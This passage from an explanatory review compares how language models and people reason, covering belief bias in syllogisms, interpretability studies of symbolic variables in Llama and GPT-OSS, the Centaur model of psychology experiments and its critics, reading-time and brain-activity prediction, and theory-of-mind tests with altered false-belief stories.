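Newer models have also made logical errors. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), found that failures persisted even in seemingly simple cases. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, got 76% of syllogisms right. One problem in the test had the premises "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", which imply that no gamblers are polite agents. Few people have any prior belief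 about whether gamblers are polite agents, so errors on problems like this are not evidence of belief bias.

### Two ways to acquire the same bias

A model could make the same errors as people without reasoning as they do. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways the bias toward believable conclusions could arise. The first is by copying training text, which contains many bad arguments for such conclusions. A model that predicts this text well will learn to produce those arguments. People may also pick up some of their reasoning habits by imitating others.

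The second possibility is that the bias is useful. Most of what people hear and most of what models read is believable, so favouring believable conclusions usually helps people be right and helps models predict the next word. In that case people and models would share a reason for the bias, but the steps that produce it could still differ.

Researchers could test these explanations by training a model on text that contains the same facts but none of people's bad arguments. If the model still favoured believable conclusions, copying could not be the whole explanation.

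The model results also weaken one argument that people have two systems of reasoning. Belief bias was a large part of the reason for proposing two systems, yet a single network can produce both biased and logical answers. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such a network may have learned to resolve conflicts between a tempting answer and a logical one. In people, researchers think this kind of control depends mainly on frontal brain regions outside the language areas.

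A study at Brown University compared how people and models learn logical rules from examples. According to The Debrief, GPT-4 and the small open model Gemma-7B matched people's accuracy on rules that combine simple statements with words like "and", "or" and "not", and improved similarly with more examples. The models did worse than people on rules that needed full first-order logic, which adds words like "all" and "some". David Badre, a cognitive scientist at Brown who was not involved, told The Brown Daily Herald (*LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, 2026) that the results suggest the networks are "relying on similar underlying computations". A learning curve offers more points of comparison than a final score, but it still measures only behaviour, and two different methods could improve at the same rate.

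### From words to variables and back

Logic applies to any content, so a reasoner that follows its rules needs some way to set the content aside. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found steps that do roughly this in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it two complete examples of a pattern and the start of a third, like this:

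- lamp, cloud, lamp
- river, seven, river
- stone, green, ...

The pattern here is ABA, in which the third word repeats the first, so the answer is "stone". In the other pattern, ABB, the third word repeats the second. The researchers chose the words at random, so the model could not rely on which words usually go together. The model was right 95% of the time. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues used such patterns with seven-month-old infants to argue that people process symbols.

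Llama completes the pattern in three stages:

1. **Turning words into variables.** In the early layers, attention heads at the last word of each complete example find the earlier word that matches it. They mainly copy that word's position and not the word itself. The second "lamp" therefore gets a label that means "same as the first word", or A for short. The second "river" gets the same label.
2. **Applying the pattern.** In the middle layers, heads at the end of the text read the labels on "lamp" and "river". Both are A, so these heads predict that A comes next.
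3. **Retrieving the word.** In later layers, other heads find the word in the A position of the third example, which is "stone", and raise its logit.

To test the first two stages, the researchers patched activations between pairs of texts like these:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First example | lamp, cloud, lamp | cloud, lamp, lamp |
| Second example | river, seven, river | seven, river, river |
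| Third example | stone, green, ... | green, stone, ... |
| Pattern | ABA | ABB |
| Correct answer | stone | stone |

The complete examples end in "lamp" and "river" in both runs, and the correct answer is also the same. But these two words have the label A in run 1 and B in run 2. If a researcher moves the B labels into run 1, the model should repeat the second word of the third example and answer "green". Because "green" is the wrong answer in both runs, the model can't get it by copying run 2's answer.

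These patches shifted the model's scores towards the predicted word. They worked in the early layers at the last word of each complete example, and in the middle layers at the end of the text, where the first two stages should occur. To find the third stage, the researchers kept the pattern the same and swapped only the two words in the last example. Those patches worked in later layers.

Yang and colleagues also switched off attention heads, starting with the ones that had the largest effects in the patching tests. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started instead with the heads that had the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all the heads to get the same result. This is strong evidence that Llama uses these stages, though only for one simple task.

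The labels keep some information about the particular words, which Yang and colleagues suggest might explain content effects. If the label for "professors" carries some of the word's meaning, the model's knowledge about professors could influence a step that should depend only on the form of the argument. They add that content effects in people may mean the brain also uses approximate symbols. Their experiment can't test either idea, because it uses patterns of random words, which can't be believable or unbelievable.

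### The right answers without variables

A network can also complete these patterns without using variables. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. They swapped the A and B labels inside each network and counted how often its answer changed to the correct one for the other pattern.

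When every word could play either role, the swap changed the answer 98% of the time. When half the words appeared only as A in the training data and the other half only as B, the networks still answered almost every problem of this kind correctly, but the swap had almost no effect. They could learn which role each word always played, so they didn't need to compare the words within an example.

This shortcut fails if the words change roles. Networks that had learned it with a vocabulary of 100 words failed when the researchers reversed the roles, although networks with much larger vocabularies succeeded.

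Variety in the training data largely determined whether a network used variables. The swap almost never worked in networks trained on 200 examples and always worked in those trained on 100,000. Some networks with small vocabularies first learned to answer accurately without variables, and developed variables only after much more training. The network's design mattered less, since even a simple network with no attention heads developed the labels.

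Li and Webb's small transformers reproduced only the first of Llama's three stages. Llama predicts a label and then looks up the word, whereas the small transformers gradually rotated their activations until the right word was in the position the output layer reads from. Two networks can therefore share one step of a solution and differ in the next, and the same could be true of a person and a model.

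### How a model keeps track of who did what

To solve a syllogism, a model has to represent which role each word plays, not just which words repeat. "All gamblers are painters" does not mean that all painters are gamblers. If the model only added together the activations for each word, it would represent both sentences the same way.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether models solve this problem by combining each word with a role, such as subject or object. Paul Smolensky, one of the study's authors, had proposed a way for networks to do this in 1990. In the version they used, the activations for a whole sentence are

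*W*(Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

where *f*ᵢ is the list of numbers for a word and *r*ᵢ is the list for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, while *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the total. A very small example uses the letters A, B and C with the values 1, 2 and 3, and gives the first position the role (1, 0) and the second the role (0, 1). The pair CA is then 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC is (1, 3).

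The researchers fitted this equation to GPT-OSS's activations on six tasks, including syllogisms, arithmetic and short computer programs. They then replaced the model's activations for each problem with the equation's output. When they used roles suited to each task, the model's average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal. The equation worked less well when they gave every word the same role.

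They could also edit the structure of a sentence. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they made "polite" describe the subject instead of the object. GPT-OSS then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer about 90% of the time.

The equation fits GPT-OSS's activations closely but imperfectly. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the model's activations at the full stop. It reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from the real activations, but 96% from the equation's version of them. The fit seems to be imperfect because the equation describes a cleaner form of a structure that the model implements only roughly. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that Llama's labels keep traces of particular words.

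McCoy, a linguist at Yale, compares the way models grasp symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a picture only from a distance (Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026)). The equation describes how GPT-OSS stores the premises of a syllogism, but not how the model draws a conclusion from them, which is the part that would have to match human deduction.

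It is also uncertain whether human minds use symbols. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, say that some of the strongest evidence that they do comes from how people combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. This evidence is behavioural, whereas researchers can directly edit the symbol-like structures in a model. McCoy and colleagues think the brain might use a similar code, but note that only studies of brain recordings could show this.

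Neither people nor models need rules for everything. The University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'* describes a study which found that models extend language patterns by analogy with examples they have seen, much as people do, rather than by applying rules.

### Written reasoning and mental effort

When a model reasons in writing, the closest human equivalent is someone thinking aloud. The two can be compared by effort, and MIT News reported in November 2025 on a study led by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko that found the "cost of thinking" is similar for reasoning models and people. She called the similarity "quite striking" because the companies that build these models aren't trying to make them think like people.

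The length of a model's written reasoning is an imperfect measure of effort. Shah and colleagues point out that it may partly reflect the model's style or required format. Even when a model writes more on the problems that take people longer, the causes can differ. An unbelievable conclusion might slow a person down because the obvious answer is hard to resist, while a model might write more because it checks extra cases.

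## Matches with human choices, reading times and brain activity

Besides statistically comparing mental effort in models and people, researchers have used models to predict which option people choose in an experiment, how long they spend on each word of a text, and how active parts of their brains are. Some of these predictions are very accurate, but it is much less clear what researchers can learn from them about the steps involved.

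### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model built to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out as text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,000 people. In one typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines. The transcript gives the instructions, then each choice and the points it won, and the model learns to predict the choices.

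Centaur was trained on choices made by 90% of the participants and tested on choices made by the rest. Its score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the option a person chose, so lower is better. Guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, which means it typically gave about 64% to the option the person chose. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58 (about 56%), and cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments averaged 0.56 (about 57%).

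Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this test puts the specialised models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to some of a person's choices and then predict the same person's other choices, but here the models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to.

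Binz and colleagues also tried experiments that were not in the training data:

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task, with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems based on a law-school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

The second test is closer to the training data than it seems, because Psych-101 includes experiments with two slot machines and with more than three. The logic problems resemble the training data less.

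Centaur's predictions could also be used to estimate how quickly people responded. People tend to respond more slowly when several options are about equally likely. Based on this relationship, Centaur's probabilities accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly 4 million response times, compared with 75% for Llama's.

### Removing the instructions

People often repeat their last choice or alternate between options, so a model could predict their choices fairly well without using information about the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur outperformed the specialised models even when the text didn't describe a task.

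Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had matched people best. In one version they removed the instructions. In another they also removed everything that happened during the task except the person's key presses. With only the key presses, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks.

In a third version, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand instructions. But Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, and the participant in the rest of the transcript did not press J every time. Someone asked to guess that participant's next key might sensibly ignore the order too. Centaur also predicted choices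 significantly worse in all three versions than with the full text, so it does use some of what the experimenters removed.

A broader test points the other way. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived. If guessing scores 0.69, for example, and a model's score worsens from 0.44 to 0.48, it keeps 0.21 of an original advantage of 0.25, or 84%. Averaged over the eight models they focused on, the results were:

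| What the text still contained | Advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| The layout and the choices, with vague phrases such as "some points" for the details | −12% |
| A minimal list of options and the choices | −26% |

A negative figure means the model did worse than guessing. These models therefore depended mostly on what the participant saw and was told, and could not predict choices well from the sequence of earlier choices alone. Part of the drop may come from the strangeness of the altered text, since a model that only lacked information could still have matched chance by guessing evenly. Although Oh and Gobet did not test Centaur itself, its success with the bare list of choices seems to be specific to certain tasks.

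The researchers also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and each trial is independent, but it did change them in a task where each offer depends on the person's previous answer.

### Choosing without a person to follow

In all of these tests the model sees what the person has done so far, which makes prediction easier. Suppose someone presses one button 50 times and then another button 50 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last press is right 98 times out of 99. But a simulation that used this rule to generate every press after the first would never switch buttons.

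Namazova and colleagues therefore let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back into the text. In one task, the first of two slot machines paid out 80% of the time for 50 rounds, and then the odds reversed. Centaur had predicted another player's choices in this task better than Llama had, but its own play adapted less well, and in some runs it never switched machines. The other player was a simple learning model, not a person, so the result is clearer evidence of a gap between predicting and playing than of a gap between Centaur and people.

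The second task used human data. People explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur's own play did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that, on the same task, Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with people's 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. The two results could both be right, because Binz and colleagues measured total reward and the amount of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often the player chose the better machine as the rounds went by.

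The third was a card-sorting test that Centaur had not been trained on, in which the player must discover a rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the correct one.

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested whether Centaur has human limits. People can usually repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could recall up to 256, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. They also got it to give reaction times of one millisecond. The digit result is more informative because a transformer can copy any number that is still in its text, so it doesn't need the limited short-term memory that psychologists were trying to measure. Training on memory experiments evidently didn't give Centaur that limit. Marr recommended looking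 for this kind of failure at the limits, and it is better evidence about the steps Centaur uses than its average score is.

### Prediction and explanation

Some critics think Centaur would explain little even if it passed all these tests. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation, and Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Marcel Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box" (The New York Times, 2025). He hopes researchers will use it as a benchmark for new theories.

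In the original study's example of this use, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a small mathematical model, which fitted the choices better than earlier theories but much worse than Centaur.

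The researchers then used Centaur to find where the small model went wrong, by looking at the choices that only Centaur predicted well. In all of these, the person had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the backing of a more reliable expert. When the researchers replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules, the small model fitted as well as Centaur. The revised model is a specific hypothesis about how people decide, which other experiments can test.

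Oh and Gobet recommend the same role for their models, because the models make no claims about mechanism. Their results also show why a good score can't identify a mechanism. On the experiments used in training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur. On 18 new experiments, the bigger models did better, and the differences between models were almost nine times larger. New experiments are therefore a more demanding test of whether a model has captured something general about people.

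Centaur has passed one such test, reported in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces Psych-201, a larger collection of nearly 26 million responses from 208,000 people. On experiments outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's responses better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The study does not address the critics' points about short-term memory or independent play.

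The main finding of Binz and colleagues is that training a model to be an assistant, the kind of model most people use, made it worse at predicting human responses. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models, and it was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. In the Qwen family of open models, the drop grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases from text and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference to its predictions for that individual.

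### Surprisal and reading times

Centaur's score, the average of −ln *p*, is an average of surprisal. Researchers more often calculate surprisal for words, using logarithms to base 2, which give a result in bits. Suppose that a model gives these probabilities after "The dog chased the":

| Next word | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| postman | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| senator | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |

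Each halving of a word's probability adds one bit of surprisal. The usual hypothesis is that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal. If each bit added 4 milliseconds (an invented figure), readers would spend 32 milliseconds longer on "senator" than on "cat".

Shah and colleagues report that surprisal has predicted fine differences in how people process sentences, judge grammar and learn words. Larger models are usually better at predicting the next word, but they do not necessarily predict reading times better, and training a model as an assistant makes its reading-time predictions worse.

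Larger models may do worse at predicting reading times because they have read far more than any person. Suppose a news story gives the full name of an obscure politician. A large model that has seen the name many times may give the surname a probability of 1/2 after the first name, a surprisal of only 1 bit. Most readers have never seen the name and will slow down. A smaller model that gives the surname a surprisal of 10 bits is worse at predicting the text but better matches the readers' slowdown.

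The mismatch may also depend on which layer of the model researchers use to measure surprisal. They normally use the final probabilities, but they can also get a provisional prediction by applying the model's last step to the activations from an earlier layer. Shah and colleagues note that surprisal from middle layers sometimes matches people's behaviour and brain responses better. A large model may therefore form a prediction much like a reader's and then improve on it in later layers. But with dozens of layers to choose from, one may fit well by chance, so researchers need to choose the layer using data from one set of readers and test it on another.

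Even an excellent fit would leave the steps open, because any system with the same expectations would give the same surprisal values.

### Predicting brain recordings

Brain recordings might seem to get closer to the steps. Researchers often use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow as an indirect sign of activity in each part of the brain. They give a person and a model the same text, then look for a weighted sum of the model's activations that predicts the activity in one brain region:

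activity ≈ *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

The *a*'s are activations, and the *w*'s are weights that the researcher fits to the recordings. The result is a correlation between predicted and recorded activity, where 1 is a perfect match.

Binz and colleagues used models' activations to predict brain activity in 94 people, who each made 300 choices in the magic carpet task or an abstract version of it. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's at every layer they compared, although Centaur's training had included no brain data. The variables of a conventional cognitive model predicted it much less well, but there were only a few of them to combine, compared with thousands of activations in a language model.

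The Centaur researchers also used brain recordings from five people who each read 1,000 six-word sentences. Predictions of this activity were best from around layer 20. Centaur's extra training on experiments raised the correlation by only 0.007 on average, and the improvement was not statistically significant at any single layer. The researchers mainly wanted to check that this training had not worsened the match for ordinary reading, and they found that it had not.

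This method is a probe for brain activity and has the usual weakness of probes. A model that represents whether the player has just won points can help predict activity in any brain region that responds to winning, even if the model and the brain use that information differently.

If a brain region responds mostly to a sentence's topic, a model can predict that region's activity well without representing who did what to whom in the way the brain does. For example, "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. A fairer test would use many such pairs and check whether the model's activations predict the difference in brain activity between the two sentences.

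### Whether language forces minds and models to converge

These matches would be stronger evidence about the steps if there were only a few ways to do the task. The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald think this may be true of language. They draw on the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer kinds of system can do it, and so the more alike the successful ones should be. On this view, the models' failure to carry is not very surprising, because addition is easy enough that people alone use many different methods. Using language fluently is much harder. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* they also point to vision, where neural networks show striking parallels with the brain's visual system.

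Philip Resnik objects at each of Marr's three levels, according to Futrell and Mahowald's summary. At the implementation level, he thinks models are too different from brains to be useful. At the computational level, he seems to accept that models and people may behave alike, but says someone must still connect this similarity to a biologically plausible account of how people process language in real time.

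Resnik's most important objection is about the algorithm. He argues that language breaks down into very distinct subproblems, whereas recognising an object may be a single hard problem, and this weakens the case for convergence. He also notes that sharks and dolphins both find prey well, but sharks do it by sensing electric fields and dolphins by using echoes.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that psycholinguists have overstated the division into subproblems, and that much evidence suggests people process sound, grammar and meaning together. If that is right, language is more like vision than Resnik allows. They also say that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from studying sharks, even where the mechanisms differ. This is a good reason to study language models, but the argument no longer depends on models and people using the same steps. Futrell and Mahowald accept that convergence is possible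 in theory but not certain.

Other critics reject the whole comparison. *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) argues that models analyse strings of words statistically, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures of phrases inside larger phrases. It adds that children need far less data and go through stages that models do not.

Futrell and Mahowald call the first of these arguments a straw man. Children also receive language as a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that they can only represent sounds. Experiments can test whether a model trained on strings learns hierarchical structure, and Futrell and Mahowald cite studies in which researchers found such structure and changed a model's behaviour by altering it. The edits to GPT-OSS, which changed whether "polite" described the economists or the tourists, are evidence of the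 same kind. Such results are strong evidence against the claim that models have only flat strings to work with, but they do not show that people represent the structure in the same way.

Both sides also appeal to "impossible" languages, whose rules no human language uses. One such rule would put "not" after the third word of every sentence, whatever the sentence's structure. Bolhuis and colleagues say that models learn such languages as easily as real ones, and cite two studies in which models did not distinguish English from English written backwards. Futrell and Mahowald cite their own work with Julie Kallini and others, in which models found every impossible variant of English harder to learn than English. Bolhuis and colleagues answer that the hardest variant was randomly shuffled words, which is not a language, and that the structured variants differed little from English.

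Both sides cite a 2003 experiment on people by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues. Futrell and Mahowald note that participants learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real language. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that a brain network involving Broca's area, a region important for language, responds differently to the impossible rules. If both descriptions are right, people learned the two kinds of rule equally well by partly different means, and researchers measuring only accuracy would have missed the difference. A model could also learn both kinds equally well by partly different means, so a better test would be whether it uses different attention heads for each.

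## False-belief stories: what models get right and where they fail

In tests of theory of mind, too, language models can answer correctly but use a different method than people do. Models have passed the standard false-belief stories since about 2023, and researchers have then changed the stories in many ways to find out how the models reach their answers.

### The first passes and the first altered stories

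In early 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave language models two kinds of false-belief story. In one, as with Sally's marble, someone moves an object while its owner is away. In the other, a character sees a container with the wrong label and cannot see inside it. To keep the models from relying on memory, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-4, the best of the 11 models in the published study, solved 75% of the tasks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) compares this to the level of six-year-old children.

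In one of Kosinski's stories, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the correct continuation, that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then made small changes that should have led to a different answer. He did the same with a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box and leaves, and John comes back. GPT-3.5 kept giving the old answer:

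| Change to the story | Old answer, now wrong | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
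| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | John thinks it is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

The last change is especially informative because it adds no glass, labels or phone calls. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so a model that tracked who did what should answer questions about him as easily as questions about John.

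Even an extra space could change GPT-3.5's answer. In one story, Sam is delighted with her transparent bag. When asked what she loves eating, the model favoured popcorn, but adding a space before one sentence switched its answer to chocolate.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score. A machine that correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply, even though it scores over 99%.

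Kosinski argues that either the tests measure theory of mind and the models have it, or psychologists must re-examine tests they have long used on children. He chooses the first option. Ullman replies that a test can be valid for people and still be weak evidence about a machine, because anyone judging another mind should also consider how it probably produces its answers. Unlike a child taking the test, a model has probably read many copies of the Sally-Anne story.

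### Where GPT-4 lost the thread

GPT-4 did no better on the transparent containers. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the step at which it went wrong. In one of their 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. GPT-4 had to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. It chose the right answer only 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

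The researchers then spelled out one missing inference at a time:

| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

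GPT-4 therefore seems to have failed to infer that someone who looks at a see-through container will recognise what it holds. The word "transparent" was not the problem. When the story stated the missing inference, the model usually drew the right conclusion about Anna's tastes. The two control sentences, about the label and about visualising, did not produce the full effect, so making the story longer or mentioning Anna's mind was not enough on its own.

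Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns, because adding the helpful sentence did not make the stories more like Kosinski's originals. But the sentence also tells the model what Anna knows, which is much of what the model should have to work out itself in a test of theory of mind. Even with this help, GPT-3.5 reached only 54%.

### How people do on the same tests

Calling the stories "trivial" assumed that people would find them easy. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* by giving altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. GPT models also did poorly, as in earlier studies.

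This weakens the argument that failing an altered story shows a lack of theory of mind, since nobody draws that conclusion about the 757 people. But the result doesn't show that people and models failed for the same reason. They might have followed a familiar script, or they might not have thought about what transparency implies. The label could also have misled them for a reason unrelated to theory of mind, since readers usually assume that a story mentions a label because it matters.

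The same study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B with about 50 people on each of five tests. People and models were almost perfect on the standard false-belief stories, including newly written ones. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony and hints, and at explaining stories that involve lies or misdirection.

GPT-4 did worse at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't make it clear. The GPT models answered that the character did know in only two of 349 responses. When the researchers asked whether the character more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 gave the right answer every time. It could make the inference but had not committed to it, which is a failure of performance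 rather than competence.

Llama 2's score, by contrast, seemed to overstate its ability. It outscored people on the faux pas test, but further tests suggested that it was simply inclined to say that characters didn't know things.

By the end of 2024, researchers were also generating difficult stories automatically. ExploreToM, by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, combines events such as moving an object, leaving a room and passing on a message, and searches for combinations that a model gets wrong. Accuracy on the resulting stories was as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B. Because the program selects stories for their difficulty, these figures reflect how easily it can find failures, not how often the models would fail on ordinary stories.

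### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Adding layers of belief might make the stories harder. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) uses seven new stories, each with ten true-or-false statements about the characters' mental states. The simplest statements involve two mental states, as in "I think you believe", and the hardest involve six. Most adults can follow about five.

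The researchers collected 29,259 answers from people in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement. GPT-4 was about as accurate as people overall and more accurate on statements with six levels of nested mental states. People were slightly but significantly more accurate than Google's Flan-PaLM. An older Google model, LaMDA, answered "true" to everything and so scored 50%.

The study compared the models with the majority human answer to each statement, which is a stricter test than it sounds because a majority is usually right more often than a typical individual. But the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the study provides little evidence about current ones.

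The depth of nested beliefs is evidently not what makes these stories hard for a language model. A model can reread the text, as Centaur could with the digits it repeated back, whereas a person has to hold the nested beliefs in mind.

### Models that reason before answering

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on new stories based on Ullman's alterations. Claude answered all the questions about misleading labels and messages correctly when it reasoned in writing, but made several mistakes when it didn't. In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without written reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked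 why.

Almost every model failed on two of the altered stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves the room. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, where Adu can plainly see it on returning. All the models answered that Adu thinks the flower is on the chest, and Claude's reasoning described the story as a "classic false belief task". The models did nearly as badly on the other story, in which Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium. Only GPT-5 earned partial credit on that one.

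De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture the room to see why the flower's new place is obvious. The stories are also ambiguous. They state that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and they omit the sentence from Ullman's version in which the character looks around. A person might reasonably answer that Adu heads for the chest as he walks in. No one tested people on these stories, so it is hard to say how serious the models' errors are.

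Older results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce give clearer evidence of a habit of seeing false beliefs everywhere. Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini on a set of rewritten Sally-Anne stories. In some the character's belief was false, and in others it was true:

| Reasoning effort of o3-mini | Correct when the belief was false | Correct when the belief was true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
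| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

More reasoning made the model more likely to answer that the character was mistaken, but no better at distinguishing false-belief stories from true-belief ones. On a test with only false-belief stories, it would have appeared to improve to near-perfect accuracy. Not every model followed this pattern. With more reasoning effort, OpenAI's o1 improved from 37% to 49% on true beliefs and stayed above 95% on false ones. GPT-4o did better on true beliefs (80.5%) than on false ones (38.5%).

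### From seeing to knowing

Two large benchmarks from 2026 point to a weakness that is also consistent with the transparent-container results. For *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) adapted 46 kinds of psychological task into more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 22 models. The strongest, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80% overall.

GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions, which children master late. It scored only 62% on the See-Know task, which asks what a character knows given what they have perceived, although children usually master this earlier. Questions about what another person can perceive were the hardest, with a median score across models of about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Pairs of human annotators agreed on every answer.

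Agreement between trained annotators doesn't measure how well ordinary people would score. The models also had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, which may have lowered the newest ones' scores.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list what each character in a story believes, including beliefs about other characters, instead of giving only a final answer. Suppose Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket while Bob is out. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly list Bob as believing that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he should assume that Alice still thinks the ball is in the box.

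Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 81% of ordinary questions about the stories correctly, but its lists of beliefs had an F1 score of 62 out of 100. F1 combines the share of listed beliefs that were right with the share of expected beliefs that the model found. Some models answered every question about a story correctly and still credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while that character was away.

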